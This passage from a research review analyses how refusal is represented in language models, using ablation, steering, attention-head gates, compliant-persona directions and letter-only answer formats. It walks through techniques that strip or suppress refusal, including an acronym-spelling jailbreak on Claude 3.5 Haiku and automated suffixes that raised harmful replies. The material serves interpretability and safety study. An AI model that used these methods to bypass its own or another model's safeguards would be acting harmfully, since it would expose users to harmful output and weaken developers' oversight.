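They measured each goal by comparing the model's output with a target text. They tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Ablating the optimised directions removed refusal about as well as ablating the averaged ones. It also caused a 40% smaller loss of accuracy, on average, on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

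The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone starts from N directions b₁ to b_N, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. It contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. To count as a refusal cone, every direction in it must control refusal, both when added and when ablated. With N = 2, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂.

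To find a cone, the researchers sampled random directions from a candidate cone, measured how well these directions and the cone's basis vectors met the three goals, and adjusted the basis vectors to improve the result. They scored the basis vectors separately because these lie on the edges of the cone, where control tends to fail first.

A cone contains infinitely many directions, so the researchers tested each finished cone by sampling 256 of them. They ablated each sampled direction in turn and measured how often the model gave harmful replies to JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the worst sampled directions became less effective as dimensions were added, especially in the smaller Qwen models. Gemma 2 2B's cone deteriorated markedly at five dimensions.

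### How a single score can produce a cone

A model can have a refusal cone of several dimensions even if one simple score determines whether it refuses. Suppose a layer's activity consists of only two numbers, and the model refuses when their sum is above 5. Harmful requests produce (4, 4) and harmless ones produce (1, 1).

| Direction ablated | Activity on a harmful request | Sum |
|---|---|---|
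| None | (4, 4) | 8, refuses |
| (1, 0) | (0, 4) | 4, answers |
| (0, 1) | (4, 0) | 4, answers |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0, answers |

Ablating any direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1) also stops the refusal. Adding any of these directions to a harmless request with a length of 4 raises the sum to at least 6 and causes a refusal. This model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, and the directions at its edges are the weakest, as in the real models.

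*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect this. To a first approximation, some changes in a model's activity don't affect its output, so adding one of them to a steering vector gives another vector that works equally well. In the example, adding or subtracting (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, so steering with (1, 1) has the same effect as steering with (2, 0) or (0, 2), even though those two are at right angles. So there can be more directions that work than mechanisms behind them.

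### Orthogonal directions and independent ones

Ablating one direction can weaken another even if the two are orthogonal (at right angles). At the point of ablation, the activations' projection onto the second direction doesn't change. But if a later layer uses the first direction to compute what it adds along the second, ablating the first also weakens the second.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in practice. They optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the averaged one. They then ablated each direction in turn and tracked activity along the other through the layers on 128 harmful instructions. In the later layers, each ablation reduced that activity.

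They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. It uses the cosine between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are orthogonal and −1 when they are opposite. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ)

and the same is true with λ and μ exchanged. In words, ablating either direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the model's activity.

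The researchers penalised departures from this condition and found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the averaged direction and of one another. Each tended to be less effective than the one before, but all worked much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four worked better than ablating the averaged direction. They also used an automated search to find text that reduced activity along one of these directions when appended to harmful requests. The model then gave harmful replies 36% of the time, so input text can affect this direction too.

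Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence supports separate contributions to refusal, but those contributions may still feed a single decision. In the two-number example, separate earlier processes could supply the two numbers, and ablating both would lower the sum further than ablating one. The researchers also note that they optimised all the directions towards the same target texts, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

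### Why one dimension can be enough

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that together reliably control a behaviour. Adding directions should improve control up to that number, but not beyond it. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

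For safety refusals, one direction gave almost all the available control, but it didn't have to be a particular direction. Three extraction methods each produced directions that gave effective control in Qwen, and two did in Llama.

Wang and colleagues test whether a second direction improves control once the first is in use, while Wollschläger and colleagues test whether other directions would also work alone. Both results hold in the two-number example. Ablating (1, 1) already reduces the sum to 0, so a second direction adds nothing, but the cone still has two dimensions.

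Wang and colleagues also studied what they call refusal in general contexts. They extracted directions by comparing refusing and cooperative replies to the same harmless questions, but even five directions did not reliably control refusal. Ablating them was ineffective in Llama and often made Qwen's replies incoherent.

This result provides little evidence about refusals where the model can't answer. In these tests, the model refused harmless questions because it was instructed to refuse everything. The extraction method may also partly explain the result. In Llama, the directions taken from finished replies failed even on plain harmful requests, where one direction taken from prompts was enough.

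In the reverse test, ablating the safety directions did little to stop refusals that followed an instruction to refuse everything. A model can therefore refuse without relying on those directions, as Llama 2 sometimes did when given its developer's standing instructions.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares refusals that have different causes. Its eleven categories fall into four groups:

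- safety and content policy, such as hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice
- requests beyond the model's abilities, including ones that treat it as a person with a body or a past
- requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer
- harmless requests that a model may wrongly refuse

For each category, the researchers built an averaged direction from 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between the resulting directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but they varied widely:

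| Categories compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Help with crime and hate speech | 0.92 |
| Unsupported and indeterminate requests | 0.80 |
| General safety and unsupported requests | 0.30 |
| General safety and incomplete requests | 0.13 |

Directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines above 0.95, so chance differences between samples don't explain the low cosines between different categories. The categories formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model cannot properly answer.

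Some of the differences may come from the style of the prompts. The general safety prompts and most of the harmless prompts come from the WildGuardMix collection, while the incomplete requests come from CoCoNot. A second safety category, also from CoCoNot, has a cosine of 0.55 with incomplete requests, far above the 0.13 for general safety. The researchers show that each category covers many subjects, so subject matter is an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't rule out differences in style.

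Son and colleagues reduce this problem with their matched requests, in which only a detail determines whether the model should refuse. The two kinds of refusal look much more similar when the wording is this closely matched. Across three chat models and further-trained versions of each, the can't-answer and safety directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike.

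*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also tests the effect of adding each direction, using 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The unmodified model refused half of each group. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction raised refusals to at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The researchers conclude that all the directions control refusal in the same way, with nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

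The directions' effects are most similar when steering is strong. At 60% of that strength, the safety and over-refusal directions made Gemma refuse at least 96% of harmless prompts, while the other four made it refuse 47% to 71%. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rate.

The directions also changed the reasons the models gave for refusing. All of Gemma's classified refusals of harmful requests cited safety or ethics when the researchers added the general safety direction, and all cited the model's limited abilities when they added the direction for unsupported requests. The pattern was less consistent in Llama 3 8B, where the direction for unsupported requests most often led the model to say that the request was unclear.

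The researchers then ablated a single safety direction and tested Gemma on prompts that it had previously refused. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of prompts in each of the four can't-answer categories, but at most 15% in any safety, policy or over-refusal category. Llama and Qwen also refused around 30% to 50% of prompts in most of the can't-answer categories, but only 11% and 15% of incomplete requests. Because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused, the figures for the other two models don't show how much ablation changed their behaviour.

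Something other than the safety direction must support the can't-answer refusals that remained in Gemma. But more than half disappeared, so can't-answer refusals and safety refusals also have much in common.

A direction built from short, clearly refused questions across all the categories gave a similar result. Ablating it removed, on average, 96% of Gemma's refusals in the safety cluster but only 35% in the other cluster. The clusters were less separate in Qwen-7B, where ablating a direction built only from WildGuardMix prompts removed 92% of refusals in the safety cluster and 76% in the other.

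Directions built from a single category usually removed few refusals in Gemma. This is weak evidence that categories have separate mechanisms, because many of these directions also failed within the cluster containing their own category. The hate-speech direction, for example, removed fewer than 1% of refusals in the safety cluster, which includes hate speech.

### When ablation changes the form of refusal

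A refusal direction may influence how a model declines as well as whether it does. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied this in Gemma 2 9B by separating two directions involved in refusal. One distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary questions. The other distinguishes ordinary questions from questions about the model's hidden instructions, which Gemma also declines to answer. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.25. The cosine similarity with the usual averaged refusal direction is 0.68 for the harmful-request direction and 0.24 for the hidden-instructions direction.

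The researchers then ablated the 250 sparse-autoencoder features most closely tied to each component. An automatic classifier counted refusals by their phrasing:

| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about hidden instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

This seems to show two separate mechanisms, but the fall from 100% to 35% overstates how much the model's behaviour changed. Much of the apparent loss of refusal was a change to softer wording. A language model judge sorted the replies into formal refusals, deflections that avoided the question, and other replies. Ablating the self-reference features reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40% and raised deflections from 35% to 50%.

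Ablating harmful-content features near the end of the network also changed some refusals from "I cannot provide instructions" to third-person warnings that a request or substance was dangerous. Claude 3.5 Haiku's reply changed similarly when Lindsey and colleagues ablated its harmful-request features.

Khindkar and Povarova also added the harmful-content direction while Gemma processed questions about its instructions. Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but safety-related words and phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave 1.1 to 2.2 per 100 tokens. The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect on wording. The experiments used only 10 to 20 prompts per category, and the list of safety phrases includes stock refusals such as "I cannot provide".

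A direction that seems to represent ignorance can also mainly reflect wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* examined the direction that best separates refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B. The ten tokens this direction promotes most are all versions of "as", the word that begins "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei interprets the direction as a late commitment to that opening, not a general representation of what the model knows.

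### One kind of refusal as the default

The number of refusal directions doesn't show whether a model refuses by default. In the two-number example, a request with neither harmful nor benign content might produce (1, 1), in which case the model would answer it, or (4, 4), in which case the model would refuse. The cone would be the same in both cases because researchers build it from only harmful and harmless requests.

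With separate kinds of refusal, a model could refuse by default when it can't answer, but need a trigger to refuse for safety. The main objection is that the two kinds seem to share features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports a core of sparse-autoencoder features common to all eleven categories, and others specific to particular subjects or styles of refusal. If both kinds depend on the same core, it may seem that either both must be defaults or neither can be.

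But different pathways can activate the same core. Let k be 1 if the model recognises that it has what it needs to answer, and 0 otherwise. One possible arrangement is:

can't-answer signal: a = max(0, 3 − 5k)

shared refusal score: s = −2 + a + 5h

| Request | a | h | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, answer known | 0 | 0 | −2, answers |
| Harmless, answer unknown | 3 | 0 | 1, refuses |
| Harmful, answer known | 0 | 1 | 3, refuses |
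| Harmful, answer unknown | 3 | 1 | 6, refuses |

The can't-answer signal is on until recognition suppresses it, as in the Claude circuit. The safety signal turns on only when the model detects harm. Because both act through the same score, a researcher who measured only that score on a request with no content would see refusal by default and might wrongly attribute it to the safety pathway.

The shared core fits this arrangement because the researchers measured it at the token just before the reply, when separate pathways could already have merged. They say their analysis captures the model's commitment to a response, not the earlier features that react to the input.

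The overlap may also be smaller than it appears. For each category, the researchers ranked 16,384 features by how much more often they fired on refused prompts than on answered ones, and kept the top 1,000. At each of three layers, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all eleven lists. But Khindkar and Povarova report that only about 91 features are active at a time in a Gemma autoencoder of the same size, so each list may include many features that rarely or never fire at this token. These features would be tied with a difference near zero, and the same ones could fill the bottom of every list. Ablating the safety direction reduced Gemma's can't-answer refusals, which is better evidence of a shared component.

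Son and colleagues present a stronger challenge to the mixed arrangement. They describe refusal as "commit-then-specify", meaning that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and later layers determine the reason. If the commitment came before any separate signals for harm or ignorance, it would be hard for only one kind of refusal to be a default. However, they measured activity at the end of the prompt, when the model could already have detected harm or an unfamiliar name at earlier tokens.

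Their probes also suggest that can't-answer refusals involve a signal of their own as well as the one they share with safety refusals. A probe trained to separate safety refusals from their harmless counterparts classified the can't-answer pairs with 80% to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on the can't-answer pairs was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* includes a pair of prompts that a model declined for different reasons. The model gave a safety refusal when asked how to erase evidence from a crime scene. When the researchers replaced the explicit references to crime with vague wording, it asked for clarification instead. This is consistent with the model needing signs of harm to give a safety refusal, but the vague wording could itself have triggered the request for clarification.

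Can't-answer refusal may be a default for some questions, but it doesn't seem to cover every question without an answer. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave models impossible mathematics and programming problems, such as finding the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction distinguished impossible problems from possible ones well. That direction was nearly orthogonal to the safety direction, with an average cosine of 0.09. The average was 0.24 before the researchers removed variation that answerable prompts share, such as topic and format.

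The models often answered anyway, for example by giving the cotangent as 0. The four models whose replies the researchers examined most closely gave almost no standard refusals. If those models declined by default until they had found an answer, they should have declined many of these problems. But familiar mathematical terms might suppress the default, as Karpathy's name apparently did in Claude.

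## Components that pass on or hold back refusal

A chat model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harm and refusal at different tokens of the prompt. Some part of the model must therefore connect the two, and other parts may interfere with the connection.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

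Models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. The request is complete either way, so refusal seems to form at least partly at those template tokens. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activity at the last token of the request with activity at the last template token before the reply.

When a model responds correctly, harm and refusal go together, so the researchers used its mistakes to separate them. They grouped the activity for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered, then checked which group each mistake resembled more:

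| Mistake | At the last token of the request | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request, refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the model's activity therefore reflects whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the template it reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

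Zhao and colleagues also calculated a direction at each position by subtracting averages. Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made a model refuse harmless requests, but the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. To show that the directions do different things, the researchers asked models whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

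The researchers conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. The unchanged "No" is weak evidence for this, because the refusal direction promotes "No" regardless of the request. The change to "Certainly" is more informative, but it may not hold for every model. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) used a harmfulness direction to reverse 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5-14B. An apparent effect in Llama 3.1 8B disappeared in a test that matched the sizes of the added vectors.

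Other evidence separates detection from response. Zhao and colleagues found that further training to accept harmful requests hardly changed how models represented the harm in them. *HARC* (2026) also treats the two directions as separable and proposes a training method to tie them together. Greg Frank's *How Alignment Routes* cites a companion study of four models in which probes detected politically sensitive questions with 94% to 99% accuracy. Of those models, Qwen2.5-7B mostly replied with propaganda, while GLM-4-9B mostly gave accurate answers.

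### From detection to a gate and its amplifiers

Frank searched for the attention heads that turn detection into refusal. Each test compared a sensitive prompt with a control that had the same structure but an acceptable subject. The main results used 120 such pairs. The sensitive prompts for Qwen3-8B were about Chinese politics, and the model refused few of them, so the Qwen3-8B results may not apply to harmful requests.

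In Qwen, the signal that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt forms at layers 15 and 16. To find the heads that use it, Frank first measured how directly each head's output favours a refusal over an answer. The highest-ranked heads were near the end of the network. The layer 17 head that Frank later identified as the gate ranked only 292nd of 1,152.

Frank next weakened the detection signal inside individual heads and measured whether the model became more willing to give the control's answer to the sensitive prompt. The ten heads with the largest effects in Qwen went on to an interchange test, which swaps a head's activity between the two prompts. Let ℓ be how improbable the model finds the control's answer, as an average negative log-probability per token. Then:

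gap = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(control)

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's activity from the control)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(control, with the head's activity from the sensitive prompt) − ℓ(control)] / gap

A gate should score above zero on both necessity and sufficiency. An amplifier should score above zero on necessity but low on sufficiency, because it strengthens a signal that it can't start. Frank also set the gate's output to zero and checked whether later heads contributed less to refusal.

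| Model | Gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The ordering is similar in all three models, but the effects are small. In a check on 20 pairs, disabling Qwen's gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for disabling random heads at similar depths.

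Like the refusal direction, these measurements come from comparing two kinds of prompt, so they can't easily distinguish a component that triggers refusal on sensitive content from one that stops suppressing refusal there. A head that suppressed refusal only on control prompts, as the default account requires, would pass both interchange tests, because its activity would make the model more likely to answer either prompt.

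The gate's attention is better evidence that it responds to sensitive content. Qwen's gate attends mainly to the sensitive word on political prompts and to ordinary punctuation on controls. A component that held back refusal when it recognised acceptable content would presumably attend to that content.

Frank also found heads that push against refusal, and their activity rises and falls in opposition to the group led by the gate. These heads push against refusal more on sensitive prompts than on controls, so they seem more likely to be offsetting refusal triggered by sensitive content than suppressing a default. If refusal were the default, the heads would need to suppress it most on acceptable requests.

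### Refusals that survive without the gate

Effects inside the network don't always change the reply. In an automatically scored test, Phi-4-mini refused 30 of 30 harmful requests, and it still refused all 30 after Frank ablated its gate. People then scored a larger set of Phi's replies without knowing which heads were missing:

| Heads ablated in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
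| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |

Even ablating all the selected groups of heads in Gemma reduced refusals only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30, so refusal in these models evidently doesn't depend on a single gate.

The result for ten heads suggests that refusal survives the loss of its gate because harm can trigger it by several routes, rather than because it is on by default. However, some of those heads could also constantly push towards refusal. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu found a similarly distributed circuit in Qwen2.5-7B. Ablating the 3,000 edges they chose cut the refusal rate in written replies from 93.8% to 20.3%, while keeping only those edges at their normal values gave a rate of 95.3%.

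The information these routes carry also varies. Reblitz-Richardson studied this in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by transferring parts of the model's moral representation between 42 pairs of matched requests. As the transferred part grew, its effect on moral judgement rose to 66% of the effect of a full transfer. Its effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%, close to the 33% from the harm direction alone.

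In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral representation carried 85% of the effect on refusal, while the harm direction carried 59%. So if Llama kept refusing after researchers ablated a narrow harm direction, it could be responding to broader moral content rather than refusing by default.

### Heads that lower refusal at the end of reasoning

Some reasoning models seem ready to refuse a request while they reason about it, but then comply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, tracked this with a probe trained to predict refusal from the model's activity. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's score rose as the model reasoned, stayed high and then dropped sharply at the tokens that mark the end of the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

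The researchers passed each attention head's output through the probe separately and found a small group of heads that lowered the score. In two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning), about 32% of replies to a standard set of harmful requests were harmful. Ablating 3% of the heads brought that share below 10%. They avoided ablating more heads when generating text because the output could collapse, so some of the improvement may come from damaged replies.

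The high score before the drop suggests that these heads suppress a refusal that is already present. However, the probe's examples of refusal all came from a collection of harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so it may have learned to detect harmful subjects rather than refusal. In that case, the model detects harm throughout its reasoning, but this information doesn't reach the closing tokens, much as Zhao and colleagues found for harmful requests that models answered.

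The inhibiting signal probably comes from the reasoning, because the closing tokens are the same for every request but the drop occurs only on harmful ones. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Yin and colleagues don't establish what in the reasoning is responsible. It could be a conclusion that the request is acceptable, or just that the model has started on the task.

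In gpt-oss-20b, a judgement about the request can change whether the model refuses. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied the beginning of the model's reasoning, an analysis that excused the request made the model comply with 6 of 10 requests it had refused, and one that incriminated the request made it refuse all 7 harmless requests. The excusing analysis resembles the benign signal that the default account needs. But the incriminating analysis shows that a judgement of harm can start a refusal, so the experiment supports both weights in the formula and does not determine b.

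Other heads support refusal at the same point in the prompt. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) examined a no-reasoning mode, in which the model's reasoning section is empty. Certain heads attended strongly to this empty section on harmful inputs, and ablating them lowered a probe's refusal score more than ablating random heads did. The study selected these heads on harmful inputs, and they may do little on harmless ones. If they also support refusal on harmless inputs, the empty section could be a standing cue to refuse, consistent with the default account, since the section itself contains no harm.

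### A compliant persona

Refusal can also depend on how the model represents its own character. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, instructed models to be compliant or not and subtracted the average activities to get a compliant-persona direction. They added it at layer 20 while the models processed 313 harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

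| Change | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona added | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| Persona added, with refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona added, with refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |

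The persona cut Llama's refusals from 97% to 2%, but more than half of its replies were incoherent or only partly compliant, so the drop overstates how often the persona produced real compliance. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals fell less, from 69.0% to 31.9%.

Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal but the persona prevents its expression in late layers. Part of their evidence follows from the experiment's design. They added the persona direction at layer 20, so removing it at that layer immediately cancels the addition, and removing it at layer 18, which had no benefit, comes too early to have an effect. The recovery from removing it at layer 22 is more informative because the persona had already passed through two layers.

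The failure of the refusal direction at layer 14 also fits their conclusion, but its 95.8% compliance rate is doubtful. One automated judge rated 98.1% of those replies unsafe, while another counted 0.8% as successful attacks.

The persona direction has a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li take these low values to rule out direct cancellation. With values this low, direct cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but adding the persona direction strongly could still subtract a noticeable amount of refusal.

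All 313 requests were harmful, so the persona could be suppressing a refusal that the harm had triggered. The persona represents a willingness to comply, which is a property of the assistant and not of the request, so it is a good candidate for p in the formula for trigger with suppression and a poor one for g.

### Instructions about the form of the answer

A model can stop refusing even when it is given no reason to think a request is acceptable. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also rewrote them as open questions without the answer options. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B refused some of the open questions but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

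The researchers used a tuned lens, which estimates from each layer's activity what the model would write next. For open-ended questions that Llama often refuses, the probability that its answer will start with a refusal rises gradually from about layer 11. For multiple-choice versions of these questions, that probability stays near zero in every layer, and the correct letter becomes likely between layers 15 and 18.

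Activity along the refusal direction is also low from the start for the multiple-choice questions. At layer 11, the cosine between Llama's activity and this direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 for the refused open questions, less than 0.04 for their multiple-choice versions, and about 0.03 for benign prompts. Refusal seems not to form here, whereas Zhong and Li's persona appears to block a refusal that has already formed. The study didn't measure a separate harm direction, so it's unclear whether the multiple-choice format stops the model from recognising harm or stops recognised harm from raising refusal.

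To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusal, the researchers ablated the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal opening rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads had little effect. The refusal probability was still low, though, and some increase is unsurprising when other openings become less likely. The top heads were also in layers 24 to 31, too late to have caused the weak refusal signal at layer 11. In Qwen, ablation didn't bring refusal back.

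Epifantsev and colleagues found that restricting the answer to a letter reduced refusal much more than presenting the item as an exam question. When a sentence presented the item as a multiple-choice question, the probability of a refusal opening stayed between 0.34 and 0.52. An added instruction to reply only with a letter reduced it from about 0.5 to 0.05. This is evidence against an argument that a defender of the default account could make, that the exam format is a benign signal because an exam question is an acceptable context.

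*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* (2026) found that neutral instructions can make models of several types and sizes less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering with a refusal direction taken from prompts without such instructions didn't restore refusal, but steering with some directions related to instructions did. Counting any ordinary instruction as benign content would weaken the default account, because harmful requests also contain instructions and so would tend to switch off a default refusal too.

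### What a defender of the default account could claim

The persona and format results fit trigger with suppression most naturally, because the inhibiting signals don't mean that the request is benign. They don't exclude a default, though, since a model with a standing refusal could have the same overrides:

trigger with suppression: s = −2 + 5h − 4p

default with an override: s = 3 − 5g − 4p

The two formulas give the same scores for harmful requests, with or without p, and for ordinary harmless ones, so more tests of this kind can't distinguish between them.

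A stronger default claim would be that a chat model normally answers harmless requests because a compliant persona, represented by the direction p, suppresses a refusal that is otherwise always on. Researchers could test this by removing p while the model processes plainly harmless requests, and by doing the same with the heads that Yin and colleagues found. If the model then gave safety refusals without any increase in harm features, that would support the default account. None of these studies appears to have tried this.

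When Llama 3.1 8B refuses a request, that outcome is apparently fixed before layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson replaced activity at that layer with activity from a more harmful matched request, and refusal increased. Replacing it with activity from a less harmful one made almost no difference at layer 16 but lowered refusal at earlier layers. The layer 16 result therefore doesn't show that the model refuses by default.

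Zhao and colleagues' study provides better evidence for refusal by default. Models refused some harmless requests even though they represented them as mostly harmless at the last token of the request. A default would explain this if the benign features were too weak to suppress the refusal.

Requests that were "closer to harmless" could still have had h above 0, and a moderate harm signal could explain the refusals, as with the harmless but alarming requests in Alex Kwon's study. Alarming words earlier in the request could also influence the template tokens through attention without much effect on the request's last token. To support the claim that models refuse by default, researchers would need to find refused requests with no more harm-related activity than answered ones at any token, and then show that strengthening benign features stops the refusals.

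## Jailbreaks in which refusal comes late

Most of the experiments so far measured a model's activity just before its reply, after it had read the whole request. If a jailbreak hides the harmful part, the model may start replying before it has recognised any harm. On the default account, it should refuse until it finds evidence that the request is safe, while on the trigger account it should answer until it recognises the harm, then refuse.

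These predictions become harder to separate if the disguise itself looks acceptable, as a word puzzle does. Applying the simple formulas before and after the model recognises the harm gives:

| Stage of the reply | Trigger | Default, neutral disguise | Default, acceptable-looking disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm not yet recognised | −2, answers | 3, refuses | −2, answers |
| Harm recognised | 3, refuses | 3, refuses | 3, refuses, if the benign signal has gone |

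A late refusal therefore doesn't rule out refusal by default. To tell whether the model refused by default or because it detected harm, researchers can check whether benign features switched off or harm features switched on shortly before the refusal.

### Spelling a word without recognising it

Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that partly works on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt contains an odd phrase whose initials spell "bomb", with instructions to put the initials together, explain how to make a bomb and answer immediately. The model wrote the word and gave a sentence of information, then declined to give detailed instructions. When the researchers asked plainly how to make a bomb, it refused from the first word.

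The attribution graph suggests that the model writes the word without ever combining its letters into an internal representation of a bomb, rather than working out the word and ignoring the danger. Separate groups of features each take the initial of one word in the phrase and promote outputs containing that letter, and their combined effect produces the correct word. The model's mistakes fit this explanation. It nearly always gets the first three letters right, but has about a 10% chance of garbling the ending.

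At this point the model does not represent what the user has asked it to explain. A model that refused until it had identified an acceptable request should refuse here, unless the puzzle counts as an acceptable request.

Once the model has written the word, the word is part of its input like any other text, yet the model still doesn't refuse. The graphs for the next few tokens show mostly copying and grammar, with no strong pathway towards refusal. The researchers found two plausible candidates for active features related to harmful requests or refusals, but on the word these reached only about 30% and 10% of their maximum activity on the plain question.

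Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model had represented a bomb and a request for instructions but had not connected them. Features for making a bomb were inactive on the word "bomb" and became active only when the reply restated the request as a phrase, where they reached roughly 80% of their activity on the plain question. This fits the earlier finding that refusal in this model depends on a harmful request from a person, not just on a dangerous subject.

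### Activating the missing feature early

The researchers tested this explanation by activating one of the features for making a bomb as soon as the model had written the word. They set it to ten times the level it reached later in the reply. This activated harmful-request features, and the model could then refuse immediately.

For comparison, they activated features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. They tried a range of strengths, but refusal never became the most likely outcome, and its probability rose from almost nothing to at most 6%. The model did sometimes refuse before the next sentence. Increasing bomb-related activity was therefore not enough, and the model apparently lacked a representation of making a bomb.

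The trigger account, unlike the simple default formula, predicts this result. If the puzzle had switched off a default refusal, adding a harm feature shouldn't have switched it back on. A formula between the two accounts could still fit the result, as in the experiments that added harm features to harmless requests. The intervention was also far stronger than the feature's natural activity and involved a single prompt.

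### Waiting for a new sentence

The model did not refuse as soon as it recognised the request. Just after the restatement, when the features for making a bomb were at about 80% of their usual level, it had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse. One word later, about 30% of its continuations avoided giving specifics. Once it named the first ingredient, it almost always continued the list until the end of the sentence or clause.

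The refusal came at the start of the next sentence. In the graph, harmful-request features combine with features for new sentences to promote the word "However". Another group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I", which would start a more direct refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues then set the new-sentence features to zero. When they kept attention patterns fixed, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond to the change, the model continued to comply. The new-sentence features therefore seem to enable refusal mainly by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. Instructions that prevented sentence breaks made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, as this explanation predicts.

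The formula for trigger with suppression describes the sequence well if p stands for the pull to finish a sentence:

s = −2 + 5h − 4p

Before the model recognises the harm, h is 0 and p is 1, so the score is −6. When it recognises the harm mid-sentence, the score rises to −1, which is still too low for refusal. At the sentence break, p falls to 0 and the score reaches 3. Grammar and consistency suppress refusal until then, but neither indicates that the request is acceptable.

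Sentence breaks may matter partly because models store information at punctuation and other separators. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that harmful-request features often activate on the line breaks between the person's request and the assistant's turn.

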